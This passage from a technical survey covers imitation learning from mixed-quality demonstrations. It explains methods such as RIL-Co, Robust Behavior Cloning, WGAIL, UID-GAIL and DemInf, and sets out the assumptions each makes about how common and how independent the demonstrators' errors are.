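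Small errors in the discount factor γ are just as dangerous in the worst case. Suppose an action gives a reward of −1 now and 1.11 one step later. A demonstrator with γ = 0.9 is almost indifferent to it, but a learner who assumes γ = 0.91 counts it as a gain of about 0.01. This tiny error can determine how the learner ranks policies that the demonstrator values almost equally. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct γ would give a reward with similar optimal policies. They later proved that the distance can reach at least 0.5 however close the two values of γ are, and that the same holds for small errors about how actions change the state.

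These theorems apply to any method that infers a reward and then uses it to rank demonstrations, because the distance measures how differently two rewards rank policies. They do not apply to a learner that merely copies a single expert, since they concern rewards.

Shah and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what happens outside the worst case. In it, random noise in the demonstrator's behaviour did more harm than systematic bias. A learner that assumed the demonstrator was optimal collected between 83% and 88% of the maximum reward when demonstrators were noise-free, whether or not those demonstrators were biased. Seeing where the demonstrator ended up was usually enough for the learner to do well. When the demonstrator was unbiased but had Boltzmann noise, the same learner collected 8.5% of the maximum.

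In theory, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality ranks policies correctly even with the wrong value of β, so it doesn't need an accurate estimate of how noisy a demonstrator is, provided the noise really has the Boltzmann form. Restricting the possible rewards can also make an error harmless. If only one transition is rewarded, for instance, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, but the learner needs to have this restriction built in from the start.

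## Assuming that most demonstrations are good

Someone who has collected a set of demonstrations may be unable to score or rank them but still be confident that most are good. This is a single fact about the whole dataset: the proportion α of optimal demonstrations is above one half. It rules out inversion, which would leave the expert with the smaller share, but it doesn't identify the good demonstrations, so each method also needs a way to find what the majority have in common.

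### Noisy labels and contaminated data

The assumption is older than its use in imitation learning. Suppose annotators label photographs of cats and dogs and get 30% of the labels wrong at random. The right label is still the more common one for any kind of photograph, so a classifier with enough data can learn to give it. If half the labels are wrong, they carry no information, and if more than half are wrong, the classifier learns to give the wrong label. GAIL's discriminator has the same problem because it treats every recorded state-action pair as expert behaviour, which makes each pair from a poor demonstrator a mislabelled example.

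Robust statistics has a similar limit. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) starts from Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model, in which a share 1−ε of the data comes from the distribution of interest and a share ε can come from any distribution. One extreme value among 101 measurements can move their mean arbitrarily far, but even if 50 of the measurements are extreme, the median stays within the range of the other 51. If outliers made up more than half the data, they could look like a sound dataset with a different centre, and no estimator could distinguish them from the good data.

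### RIL-Co

*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2021) applies the theory of noisy labels to imitation. Its method, RIL-Co, trains a policy against a discriminator, as GAIL does. The discriminator gives each state-action pair $x$ a score $g(x)$, which should be positive for expert behaviour and negative for anything else. Its loss is $\ell(g(x))$ on pairs labelled expert and $\ell(-g(x))$ on pairs labelled non-expert.

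The loss has to be symmetric, which means that for some constant *c*

$$\ell(z)+\ell(-z)=c \quad\text{for every } z.$$

The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{z})$ has this property, with *c* = 1, but the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which GAIL uses, does not. Suppose a poor demonstrator's pair is labelled "expert" and the discriminator correctly scores it −10. The logistic loss on that pair is about 10, so a few such pairs can dominate training, whereas the sigmoid loss never exceeds 1. Symmetry also makes the effect of wrong labels easy to calculate, because the loss under a wrong label is always *c* minus the loss under the right one.

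The objective is a balanced risk, which gives equal weight to the two sides that the discriminator has to separate:

$$R(g;p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[\ell(g(x))]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell(-g(x))].$$

The discriminator learns to separate the demonstrations, $\rho'=\alpha\rho_E+(1-\alpha)\rho_N$, from a blend of non-expert behaviour and the learner's own, $\rho^\lambda_\pi=\lambda\rho_N+(1-\lambda)\rho_\pi$. The discriminator minimises its classification risk, while the policy maximises it. IC-GAIL uses a similar blend but builds it from an oracle's confidence scores.

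The analysis rests on a further assumption, that the learner's behaviour is itself a mixture of the other two:

$$\rho_\pi=\kappa\,\rho_E+(1-\kappa)\,\rho_N.$$

Tangkaratt and colleagues reason that an untrained policy resembles a non-expert, with κ near 0, and that training makes it more like the expert. This is a strong simplification. An untrained robot may flail in ways that no demonstrator did, and a half-trained one may perform much better in some states than in others, which a single κ cannot represent.

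Given the assumption, expert behaviour makes up a share α of the demonstrations and a share κ(1−λ) of the blend. The labels are wrong for the expert's part of the blend and for the non-experts' part of the demonstrations. Replacing each loss under a wrong label by *c* minus the loss under the right one gives the paper's central lemma:

$$R(g;\rho',\rho^\lambda_\pi)=\big(\alpha-\kappa(1-\lambda)\big)\,R(g;\rho_E,\rho_N)+\tfrac{c}{2}\big(1-\alpha+\kappa(1-\lambda)\big).$$

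The last term does not depend on $g$, so as long as the coefficient α − κ(1−λ) is positive, the discriminator that does best on the contaminated data is also the one that would do best with perfect labels. Its risk on perfectly labelled data is below *c*/2, the risk of guessing, so the expression rises with κ. The policy that maximises it has κ = 1 and behaves exactly like the expert.

Since κ can be as high as 1, the coefficient is guaranteed to be positive only if λ is above 1−α. RIL-Co sets λ to 0.5, which meets this condition whenever α is above 0.5.

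| Expert share of the learner's behaviour, κ | Coefficient when α = 0.6 | Coefficient when α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

When α is 0.4, the sign reverses once κ passes 0.8. Minimising a negative multiple of the risk means maximising the risk, so the discriminator starts to score expert behaviour as bad and the policy moves away from it. At κ = 0.8, the blend is 40% expert behaviour, like the demonstrations, so the discriminator cannot distinguish the two. In the earlier example where the expert always goes left, the learner would stall at going left 80% of the time, which is still better than the 40% it would copy under GAIL.

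A larger λ would prevent the stall. With λ = 0.7, the coefficient never falls below 0.1 even when α is 0.4. But the learner's own behaviour would then make up only 30% of the blend, which weakens the signal that trains it. Knowing that 0.7 is enough would also require knowing something about α.

This requires samples from $\rho_N$, which are not available without labels. RIL-Co instead uses pseudo-labelling, treating the demonstrated pairs that a discriminator scores lowest as non-expert. A discriminator trained on its own pseudo-labels tends to become overconfident, so Tangkaratt and colleagues used co-pseudo-labelling. They split the demonstrations in two, trained a discriminator on each half, and had each one select likely non-expert pairs for the other. This helps with accidental mistakes, which two discriminators trained on different data are unlikely to share.

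It gives much less protection against a mistake that both halves of the data make likely. If poor demonstrators supply 60% of the data and have similar habits, both discriminators may pick the expert's pairs as the suspect ones. The lemma then holds with the two groups swapped. The coefficient becomes 0.6 − 0.5κ, where κ now measures how closely the learner resembles the poor demonstrators, and it stays positive until the learner matches them. When good data is in the minority, the outcome could therefore range from partial success to complete inversion, depending on which pairs receive pseudo-labels.

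*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* tests RIL-Co on four simulated robots, using expert data mixed with data from partly trained policies. As the share of bad data rose towards 40%, the returns of GAIL and other competing methods fell, while RIL-Co was the most robust. It also did better than versions without the symmetric loss or without the second discriminator. Good data were always in the majority, as the theory assumes, so these results support the theory but don't show how the method performs when most of the data are bad.

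### Copying the commonest action

RIL-Co has to train by acting in the environment, which can be slow and can damage a real robot. *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) uses only the recorded demonstrations. It assumes a noisy expert who acts optimally most of the time but at each step has a small probability ε of following some worse policy, perhaps because of a distraction. It also assumes that rewards tend to decline once these lapses begin, since a lapse leads to states that an optimal expert would never visit.

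The method trains a policy by ordinary behavioural cloning and then repeats the training with a weight on each recorded action, equal to the probability that the previous policy gave it:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho'}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\big].$$

The new policy then supplies the weights for the next round. Sasaki and Yamashina split the data into several parts once, at the start. In each round, they train a policy on each part and average the results.

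In the example where 60% of recorded moves go left, the policy from the first round goes left 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the policy fits the weighted data exactly, every further round multiplies the odds by 1.5. The probability of going left rises to 0.69 after two rounds, 0.88 after five and 0.98 after ten. If only 40% of the moves go left, the probability falls to 0.02 after ten rounds. In each state, the method gradually moves almost all the probability to the most common action in the data.

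When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, the repeated weighting favours the action with the highest density, which may not come from the majority of the demonstrations. Suppose good demonstrators supply 60% of the data and spread their actions evenly over an interval of width 0.6, while a faulty script supplies the other 40% within a separate interval of width 0.1. The density is 1 in the first interval and 4 in the second, so the weighting would favour the script. Sasaki and Yamashina's argument that the policy moves towards the expert's actions requires ε to be "sufficiently small", but they give no threshold.

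They report policies much closer to optimal than those from plain behavioural cloning, and *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the method as a baseline. Liu and colleagues object that the weighting can reinforce its own errors. If an outlier gets a large weight early on, later rounds increase its influence. A good action that is rare or hard to fit gets a small weight, and the learner loses information it needed.

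### Medians and sparse noise

Liu and colleagues' alternative, Robust Behavior Cloning, replaces the average loss in behavioural cloning with a median of means. The learner randomly divides the state-action pairs into batches, calculates the average loss in each, and uses the batch with the median loss. A few outliers can ruin the batches they fall into, but they cannot move the median far if most batches are clean.

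An adversary picks a share ε of the pairs, where ε is below one half, and replaces them with anything. To keep most batches clean, the batch size *b* must be at most 1/(3ε). If a tenth of the pairs are bad, a batch may hold three. In the worst case, each bad pair lands in a different batch, which spoils 30% of the batches. Since a batch needs at least one pair, this rule works only when ε is at most one third, although the problem is defined for any ε below one half. At ε = 0.2 the rule already limits each batch to one pair, and the median of means becomes a plain median.

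The full method is a contest between two policies:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi'}\;\operatorname*{median}_{j}\;\big(\ell_j(\pi)-\ell_j(\pi')\big),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the average loss in batch *j*. The challenger π′ looks for a policy that fits the middle batch better than π does, and π tries to leave it no room for improvement. Both do best by approaching the expert's policy. Liu and colleagues proved that, if the expert's policy is among a finite set Π of candidates, then with high probability

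$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big\|\hat\pi-\pi_E\big\|_{TV}^2 = O\!\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}+\tau\right).$$

The left side is the squared distance between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits. *N* is the number of pairs, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and τ is the value of the objective when training ends.

The first term shrinks as data accumulate, at the same rate as for behavioural cloning on clean data, which Liu and colleagues emphasise. But τ includes a part proportional to ε, which more data does not remove. No method could remove it entirely, since an adversary who controls a tenth of the data can rewrite everything recorded at a junction that accounts for a tenth of the data, leaving no trace of the expert's choice there.

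In tests on four simulated robots with 60,000 state-action pairs, Robust Behavior Cloning trained with up to 20% of the pairs corrupted performed almost as well as behavioural cloning trained on clean data. However, it took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to reach 95% of the expert's performance. The corruption was milder than the theory allows. Liu and colleagues replaced the actions in randomly chosen pairs with extreme or random values but kept the states, so the data included only states that the expert had reached, and not the other states that a poor demonstrator might reach.

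Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, apply the majority assumption to inferring a reward. Their noise is sparse, meaning that most demonstrations are close to optimal and a few may be very far from it. Each recorded action has its own unknown reliability *w* between 0 and 1, and the model gives it the probability

$$P(a|s,w,R)=\frac{e^{\,w\,Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\,w\,Q^*(s,a')}},$$

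where $Q^*$ depends on the reward *R*. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with a separate *w* for each action in place of a single β. When *w* is 0, every action is equally likely and the recorded one reveals nothing about the reward. Suppose there are two actions and the demonstrator took the worse one, which costs 2 in return. With *w* = 1 the model gives this choice a probability of 0.12, and with *w* = 0 a probability of 0.5. The learner can therefore explain an odd action by calling it unreliable instead of bending the reward to fit it.

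To keep the learner from treating every action as unreliable, Zheng and colleagues write an action's reliability *w* as $e^{-z^2}$ and give *z* a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak favours a reliability of 1 for most actions, and the tails allow a few to fall almost to 0. A Gaussian prior has thinner tails, so it leaves the worst outliers with some influence. The algorithm alternates between estimating each action's reliability under the current reward and estimating the reward while giving unreliable actions less weight.

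On simulated grids where 10% of the trajectories were anomalous, the Laplace version recovered the reward and detected the anomalies better than both the Gaussian version and a method that trusted every demonstration equally. Zheng and colleagues also tested their method on more than 3,000 taxi trips across about 500 road segments in Shenzhen. About 10% of the trips in their training set were either obvious detours, labelled by people, or drives without a passenger. Their method predicted held-out trips with passengers better than the competing methods did. The drivers without passengers were not driving badly, but they were looking for customers rather than heading for a destination. The method therefore needed most trips to share the same goal, which Zheng and colleagues ensured when they chose the trips.

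| Method | Bad data that the theory allows | Bad data in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|
| RIL-Co | Below 50% of state-action pairs | Up to 40% |
| Behavioural cloning from noisy demonstrations | A small probability of a lapse at each step, with no stated limit | – |
| Robust Behavior Cloning | Below 50% of pairs by definition, at most a third by the batch rule | Up to 20% |
| Sparse-noise Bayesian method | "A few" demonstrations, with no stated limit | About 10% |

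### A majority of what?

Someone who says most demonstrations are good probably means that most trajectories are good from start to finish. The methods instead count state-action pairs or compare actions within a state. Most trajectories can be good even when most pairs, or most actions in a given state, are bad.

The share of good demonstrations can differ from α, the share of good state-action pairs, simply because demonstrations vary in length. If 60 good demonstrators finish a task in 100 steps each and 40 novices take 300 each, the good demonstrators supply 6,000 pairs and the novices 12,000, so α is one third even though 60% of the demonstrations are good. When failures end early, as when a robot falls over in its first second, α is higher than the share of good demonstrations.

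Occasional errors can make most trajectories flawed even when almost every action is good. A demonstrator who errs at 1% of steps completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Discarding every flawed trajectory would waste most of the data, but Sasaki and Yamashina's method suits this case well because the right action is still the most common one in every state the demonstrator visits.

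Repeated weighting works badly when poor demonstrators are concentrated in particular states. Suppose 70 of 100 drivers are good and only 7 of those pass through a certain junction, while all 30 poor drivers reach it and turn the wrong way. Wrong turns make up 81% of the actions recorded at the junction, and repeated weighting will push that share towards 100%. The guarantee for Robust Behavior Cloning offers little help here, because it averages over the states that the expert visits, and the expert is seldom at the junction.

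In theory, RIL-Co does better here. With the right samples of non-expert behaviour, its discriminator compares how often each group produces a given state-action pair, and only good drivers produce the correct turn. Good demonstrations then need to be a majority only overall, even if they are a minority at the junction. This advantage again depends on the pseudo-labels, because the correct turn is the unusual one at the junction and a discriminator may take it for the mistake.

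*Discriminator Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* criticises earlier offline methods for needing most of the data to come from experts. Whether they do depends on how the mistakes are distributed.

### When errors cancel and when they survive

If demonstrators' mistakes are independent, good behaviour can win a vote even when it makes up much less than half of the demonstrations. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained language-model-style networks to predict the next character in transcripts of human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. They did not give the networks the rules or the players' ratings.

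At a sampling temperature of 1, such a network plays each move as often as the players did, and near 0 it almost always plays the most likely move. A common way to apply the temperature is to raise each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescale the results to sum to 1. In the left-or-right example, ten rounds of Sasaki and Yamashina's weighting have exactly the same effect as sampling this way at temperature 0.1, so the chess experiment is also relevant to their method.

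Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 never beats the best of its demonstrators if all of them contribute equally in every position, because its expected reward is then the average of theirs. At low temperature, it can beat the best demonstrator if the most common action earns more than that demonstrator does. This happens, for example, when a player finds the best move with some probability and otherwise moves at random. If the player finds the best move 10% of the time and there are 30 legal moves, random choice raises the best move's share to 13%, while each other move is played 3% of the time. The most common recorded move is therefore the best one, even though 87% of the recorded moves are wrong.

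The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. For the first network, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the average probability of winning, as estimated by the chess program Stockfish, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The gain exceeded 5 percentage points in a few positions, which fits the idea that voting mainly removes occasional blunders.

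The network trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because these players' moves vary less than those of weaker players. On their account, a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player with random errors added, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player with random errors added. They did find less variety in the stronger group's moves, but they could measure it only in positions that occur often, which excludes most of the middle game. The explanation is therefore plausible but not well tested. If it is right, the errors that remain at 1500 are largely mistakes that most players of that strength share.

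In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors directly. They invented a fictional world and simulated experts who each knew some facts about it and held false beliefs about the rest. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and the errors were independent, a language model trained on data from 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

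This depends on the demonstrators making independent errors. In the chess example, if 20% of players chose the same tempting bad move and 13% found the best one, lowering the temperature would make the network play the bad move almost every time. Adding more players with the same habit would not help. WGAIL also depends on errors being independent.

Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions, and they describe another way for a model to surpass its sources. It works if people produce more data about what they know than about what they don't, as when lawyers write most of the comments on law. With two experts *a* and *b*, beating both requires

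$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well expert *a* does on input *x* and $g_a(x)$ is that expert's share of the data there. In simulations where each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, accuracy became almost perfect with enough experts, and it rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects.

Demonstrators don't always choose the states they reach. At the awkward junction, the good drivers are better but supply only 19% of the data, so the product in the formula is negative. The same can happen wherever mistakes lead to states that competent people avoid, such as a skid or a dropped tool, because the people who make those mistakes record the most behaviour there.

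## Estimating quality from training signals and data statistics

Majority methods start from an explicit assumption about the dataset. Other methods calculate a quality score for each demonstration from numbers already available, such as the discriminator's output during training or the predictability of the recorded actions. Such a score is useful only if it tends to be higher for better behaviour, an assumption that is easier to overlook because it is implicit in the choice of score.

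### How WGAIL derives its weights

WGAIL adds a weight $w(s,a)$ for each recorded state-action pair to GAIL's objective:

$$\min_{\pi_\theta}\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho'}\big[w\log(1-D)\big].$$

The learner $\pi_\theta$ then imitates the reweighted data $w\rho'$. 2IWIL also imitates reweighted data, but it takes the weights from an oracle's confidence scores, while Wang and colleagues derive theirs from the discriminator and the learner's policy.

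They first work out what the weights should be. Let $\bar\pi$ be the single policy that reproduces the mixed demonstrations. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more return action *a* brings in state *s* than $\bar\pi$ gets there on average. A better policy $\tilde\pi$ should favour actions with a high advantage without moving too far from the data, so in each state it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\tilde\pi}[A(s,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi),$$

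where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and β sets the price of moving away. The solution is

$$\tilde\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\bar\pi(a|s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta},$$

so the ideal weight is $w=e^{A/\beta}$. Wang and colleagues prove that $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well as $\bar\pi$ from every state.

The next step brings in the discriminator. After a warm-up in which every weight is 1, Wang and colleagues assume that the learner visits roughly the same states as the demonstrators, so only the action probabilities differ. The best possible discriminator is then

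$$D=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta+w\,\bar\pi}.$$

This still contains $\bar\pi$, which nobody has measured, and the ideal weight contains the advantage, which depends on a reward the learner never sees. Wang and colleagues remove both unknowns at once by replacing $A(s,a)$ with $\log\bar\pi(a|s)$, an identity they take from earlier work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Since $A=\beta\log w$, it follows that $\bar\pi=w^\beta$. Substituting this into the discriminator and solving for the weight gives

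$$w(s,a)=\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{D(s,a)}-1\Big)\,\pi_\theta(a|s)\Big]^{\frac{1}{\beta+1}}.$$

GAIL already computes everything on the right-hand side of this formula. WGAIL alternates between updating the weights with the formula and taking a step of weighted GAIL. The formula requires an optimal discriminator, which training does not produce in practice. Wang and colleagues argue that the discriminator is closest to optimal early in training, when it improves much faster than the policy, so they stop updating the weights partway through.

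### The assumption in the derivation

Replacing the advantage with $\log\bar\pi(a|s)$ means assuming that common actions are good. This assumption is reasonable for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, but it may not hold for a mixture of good and bad demonstrators.

If the discriminator is optimal, $(1/D-1)\pi_\theta$ equals $w\bar\pi$, so the learner's policy cancels out and repeated updates converge to $w=\bar\pi^{1/\beta}$. The learner's target is then proportional to $\bar\pi^{\,1+1/\beta}$, so with β = 1, WGAIL squares the demonstrators' action probabilities and renormalizes them. In the one-state example where 60% of the recorded moves go left, this raises the probability of left to about 69% (0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16)), which is an improvement because left is the better action.

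If only 40% of the moves go left, squaring lowers that share to 31%, whereas weights based on the true advantages would raise it to 64%. Going left earns 1 when the average is 0.4, an advantage of 0.6, while going right has an advantage of −0.4. The proof that the reweighted policy is an improvement applies to the true advantages but not to their replacement.

Wang and colleagues describe the new policy as a "lower-temperature version" of the old one. WGAIL is therefore similar to low-temperature sampling and to Sasaki and Yamashina's repeated weighting, but it is milder than repeated weighting because the power stays at 1 + 1/β however long training lasts.

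As in the chess experiment, good behaviour doesn't have to be in the majority if mistakes are scattered. Suppose 30% of demonstrators take the right action and the rest split evenly among seven different mistakes. Squaring the action probabilities and renormalising them raises the right action's probability from 30% to 56%. If the other 70% all make the same mistake, the same operation lowers it to 16%.

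*PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with using quality scores as weights. If a poor action with a score of 0.2 is five times as common as a good one with a score of 0.8, the poor action still has more total weight, 1.0 to 0.8. WGAIL's weights, with β = 1 and an optimal discriminator, would increase the poor action's lead from 5:1 to 25:1.

### WGAIL in tests

Wang and colleagues tested WGAIL on four simulated robots, with five random seeds each. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning and saved three checkpoints, the last of which was optimal. They then mixed equal amounts of data from two or all three checkpoints. The score was the distance the robot traveled.

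| Robot | Checkpoints 1 and 2: GAIL / WGAIL | Checkpoints 1 and 3: GAIL / WGAIL | All three: GAIL / WGAIL | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged) | 84.5 / 111.8 | 113.6 / 182.0 | 123.0 / 172.6 | 177.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 102.2 / 120.7 | 85.3 / 190.2 | 111.6 / 187.6 | 195.8 |
| Walker2d | 6.7 / 5.3 | 10.8 / 18.1 | 7.2 / 14.4 | 24.7 |
| Hopper | 10.1 / 12.1 | 11.8 / 14.5 | 14.3 / 15.6 | 18.6 |

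The gains on Ant and HalfCheetah are large. With data from all three checkpoints, only a third of the demonstrations were optimal, yet the average weights on Ant were correctly ordered, at 0.007, 0.141 and 0.587 from the worst checkpoint to the best. This may be easier with checkpoints than with human data. Reinforcement learning usually makes a policy less random as it improves, so an early checkpoint's actions are likely to be widely spread, which makes each one rare. People with a bad habit repeat the same action, so bad actions may not be rare in human data.

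Both parts of the formula seem to matter. On Ant, when Wang and colleagues used 1/*D* alone as the weight, the robot travelled 155.9 on the mix of checkpoints 1 and 3, much farther than with GAIL but not as far as with the full method. On the mix of checkpoints 1 and 2, it travelled 82.5, slightly less than with GAIL.

They also varied the proportion of optimal data, α, on Ant. Both GAIL and WGAIL failed with α at 0 or 0.125. WGAIL outperformed GAIL at 0.25, by a wider margin at 0.5, and still led at 0.75. The two were about equal when all the data were optimal. WGAIL can therefore work without a majority of optimal data, at least with this kind of poor data, but it needs a substantial minority.

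Later tests found a similar limit. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, lowered the share of optimal data on Ant from 50% to about 17%. WGAIL was the best method at 50%, but below 25% it was no better than GAIL, and Sasaki and Yamashina's method did worse than behavioural cloning. Liu and colleagues found that WGAIL did worse than GAIL on Walker2d, which they attributed to the low share of optimal data.

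WGAIL improved little on GAIL in Atari games. In Beam Rider it scored 1,835, compared with 1,541 for GAIL and 2,637 for the expert. In Seaquest it scored 649, compared with 591 for GAIL and 1,840 for the expert. In Hero it scored slightly below GAIL. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a general weakness of adversarial methods on Atari, which better weights cannot fix.

### Treating demonstrations as unlabelled data

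UID-GAIL (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) changes what the discriminator compares instead of assigning weights. It uses an idea from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on examples known to belong to one class and unlabelled examples from both classes, such as confirmed cases of a disease and untested patients. UID-GAIL treats the learner's own behaviour as the known class and the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture.

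Suppose that a share μ of the demonstrations resembles what the learner currently does, and call the rest the residual:

$$\rho'=\mu\,\rho_{\pi_\theta}+(1-\mu)\,\rho_{\text{res}}.$$

The discriminator should separate the learner from the residual only. Nobody can sample the residual directly, but rearranging the equation gives $(1-\mu)\rho_{\text{res}}=\rho'-\mu\rho_{\pi_\theta}$, and samples of both terms on the right are available. The objective becomes

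$$\min_{\pi_\theta}\max_D\;\min\!\Big\{0,\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho'}[\log(1-D)]-\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log(1-D)]\Big\}+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log D].$$

The expression in braces estimates an average of $\log(1-D)$ over the residual. That average cannot be positive, but the expression is a difference between two estimates and can come out positive, so the objective caps it at zero.

In the example where 60% of recorded moves go left, suppose μ is 0.5 and an untrained learner goes left only 20% of the time. The learner's contribution is then 0.1 for left and 0.4 for right. Subtracting these from the recorded shares of 0.6 and 0.4 leaves 0.5 and 0, so the residual is all left moves and the learner shifts toward left, the good move. It also shifts left when good moves are in the minority. If only 40% of recorded moves go left, the same learner leaves a residual that is 60% left.

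The effect fades as the learner improves. In the first example, once the learner goes left 60% of the time, the residual is also 60% left. If the learner goes left 80% of the time, the residual is only 40% left, which pulls the learner back toward 60%. Wang and colleagues prove that training reaches its optimum when the learner, the residual and the full dataset all have the same distribution. In theory, a fully trained UID-GAIL therefore copies good and bad demonstrations alike, as GAIL does. Any lasting benefit must come from learning the good demonstrations first and ending training before the learner picks up the rest.

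The order of learning depends on an untrained policy resembling the poor demonstrations, much as RIL-Co assumes that such a policy resembles a non-expert. An untrained policy may resemble a clumsy novice, but it looks nothing like a practised driver who always takes a dangerous shortcut, so the shortcut stays in the residual with the good driving.

The experiments used three simulated robots. The poor data came either from training checkpoints or from an optimal policy with random noise added to its actions, and both kinds suit the assumption fairly well. UID-GAIL continued to outperform GAIL on Ant as the share of optimal data fell to 17%. Four of six comparisons with GAIL gave a p-value below 0.05, and the exceptions were Ant with checkpoint data (0.07) and Walker2d with noisy data (0.16). As the theory predicts, UID-GAIL's discriminator separated good demonstrations from bad ones far better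 than GAIL's did, but it recognised fewer of the good ones as training went on.

Wang and colleagues say that UID-GAIL needs no prior information because μ can be treated as an ordinary hyperparameter. They tried several values, and 0.7 gave the highest true reward in most cases. Choosing μ this way is tuning against the true reward, although the results did not depend strongly on μ.

One test used human data and required a simulated robot arm to fit nuts onto pegs. UID-GAIL did better than the four other methods tested, but the dataset contained only ten recordings, three of which counted as optimal.

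### Scoring demonstrations before training

WGAIL and UID-GAIL estimate the quality of demonstrations during training, which requires the policy to interact with the environment. Robotics researchers more often record a few hundred demonstrations by remote control, discard some, and train a policy offline on the rest. They call the selection step curation, and it requires a score they can compute from the recordings alone.

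Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, use the mutual information between states and actions, which measures how much knowing the state helps to predict the action:

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A|S).$$

*H*(*A*) is the entropy of the actions across the whole dataset, and *H*(*A*|*S*) is the entropy that remains once the state is known. Good data should have varied actions overall but predictable actions in each state. *H*(*A*) is included because a robot that always does the same thing is perfectly predictable but useless. Actions that are predictable in each state are easier for a policy to fit, and they suggest that the demonstrator was not reacting to something the robot's cameras miss.

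Mutual information between states and actions measures how closely actions follow states, so it cannot distinguish a demonstrator who is always right from one who always does the opposite. Suppose there are two equally common states and two actions, and the correct behaviour is to go left in the first state and right in the second. A demonstrator who does this scores 1 bit, but so does one who goes right in the first state and left in the second. A demonstrator who chooses at random scores 0, as does one who always goes left.

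The method, DemInf, estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the mutual information of the dataset:

1. Train two neural networks to compress states and short sequences of actions into a few numbers each.
2. For each recorded pair, find the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, counting a pair as near only if both its state and its action are near.
3. Count the states within that distance, $n_s$, and the actions within it, $n_a$, and give the pair the score $-\psi(n_s+1)-\psi(n_a+1)$, where ψ is the digamma function, which grows like a logarithm.
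4. Limit extreme scores, average over each demonstration and discard the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

If other demonstrators took similar actions in similar states, the *k*-th neighbour is close and few other states lie within that distance. For example, with 5 states and 20 actions within it, the score is −4.7. If they acted differently, the search must extend further to find matching actions. With 50 states and 60 actions within the distance, the score is −8.0.

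Hejna and colleagues average scores over whole demonstrations because the scores of single steps can mislead. In a task where a robot puts a square nut on a peg, even skilled operators scored lowest while grasping the nut, since the exact moment to close the gripper is hard to predict, so removing low-scoring steps would have removed the grasp.

DemInf was tested on simulated tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, on a real robot arm and on recordings members of the public made with a two-armed robot. Experts had graded the demonstrations, and DemInf's quality estimates matched the grades more consistently than the alternatives did. On RoboMimic, policies trained from images on the selected data beat policies trained on all the data, by more than 10% on a task that involves moving a can. On the real arm, policies trained on the half of the data DemInf selected always beat policies trained on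 a random half, but training on all the data worked slightly better for putting a pen in a cup. The real-arm test favoured DemInf because operators deliberately made half the demonstrations poor, with dropped objects, detours and jerky movements that made their actions less predictable.

### When the mistakes are predictable

Mutual information is the average of $\log p(a|s)-\log p(a)$ over the data. WGAIL uses the first term in place of the advantage, so DemInf also tends to favour actions that are common in a given state. At the junction where 81% of recorded turns are wrong, a wrong turn contributes +0.70 bits and a correct one −1.40 bits, if the two turns are equally common across the whole dataset. Averaging reduces the effect of such moments, but it also means that one disastrous step in an otherwise smooth recording of 300 steps barely changes the score.

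Hejna and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: pauses raise the score because a paused robot is very predictable. They recommend removing pauses and making sure that every demonstration completes the task, because DemInf assumes it does. Someone has to check for completion, and the resulting record of success or failure is a coarse quality label.

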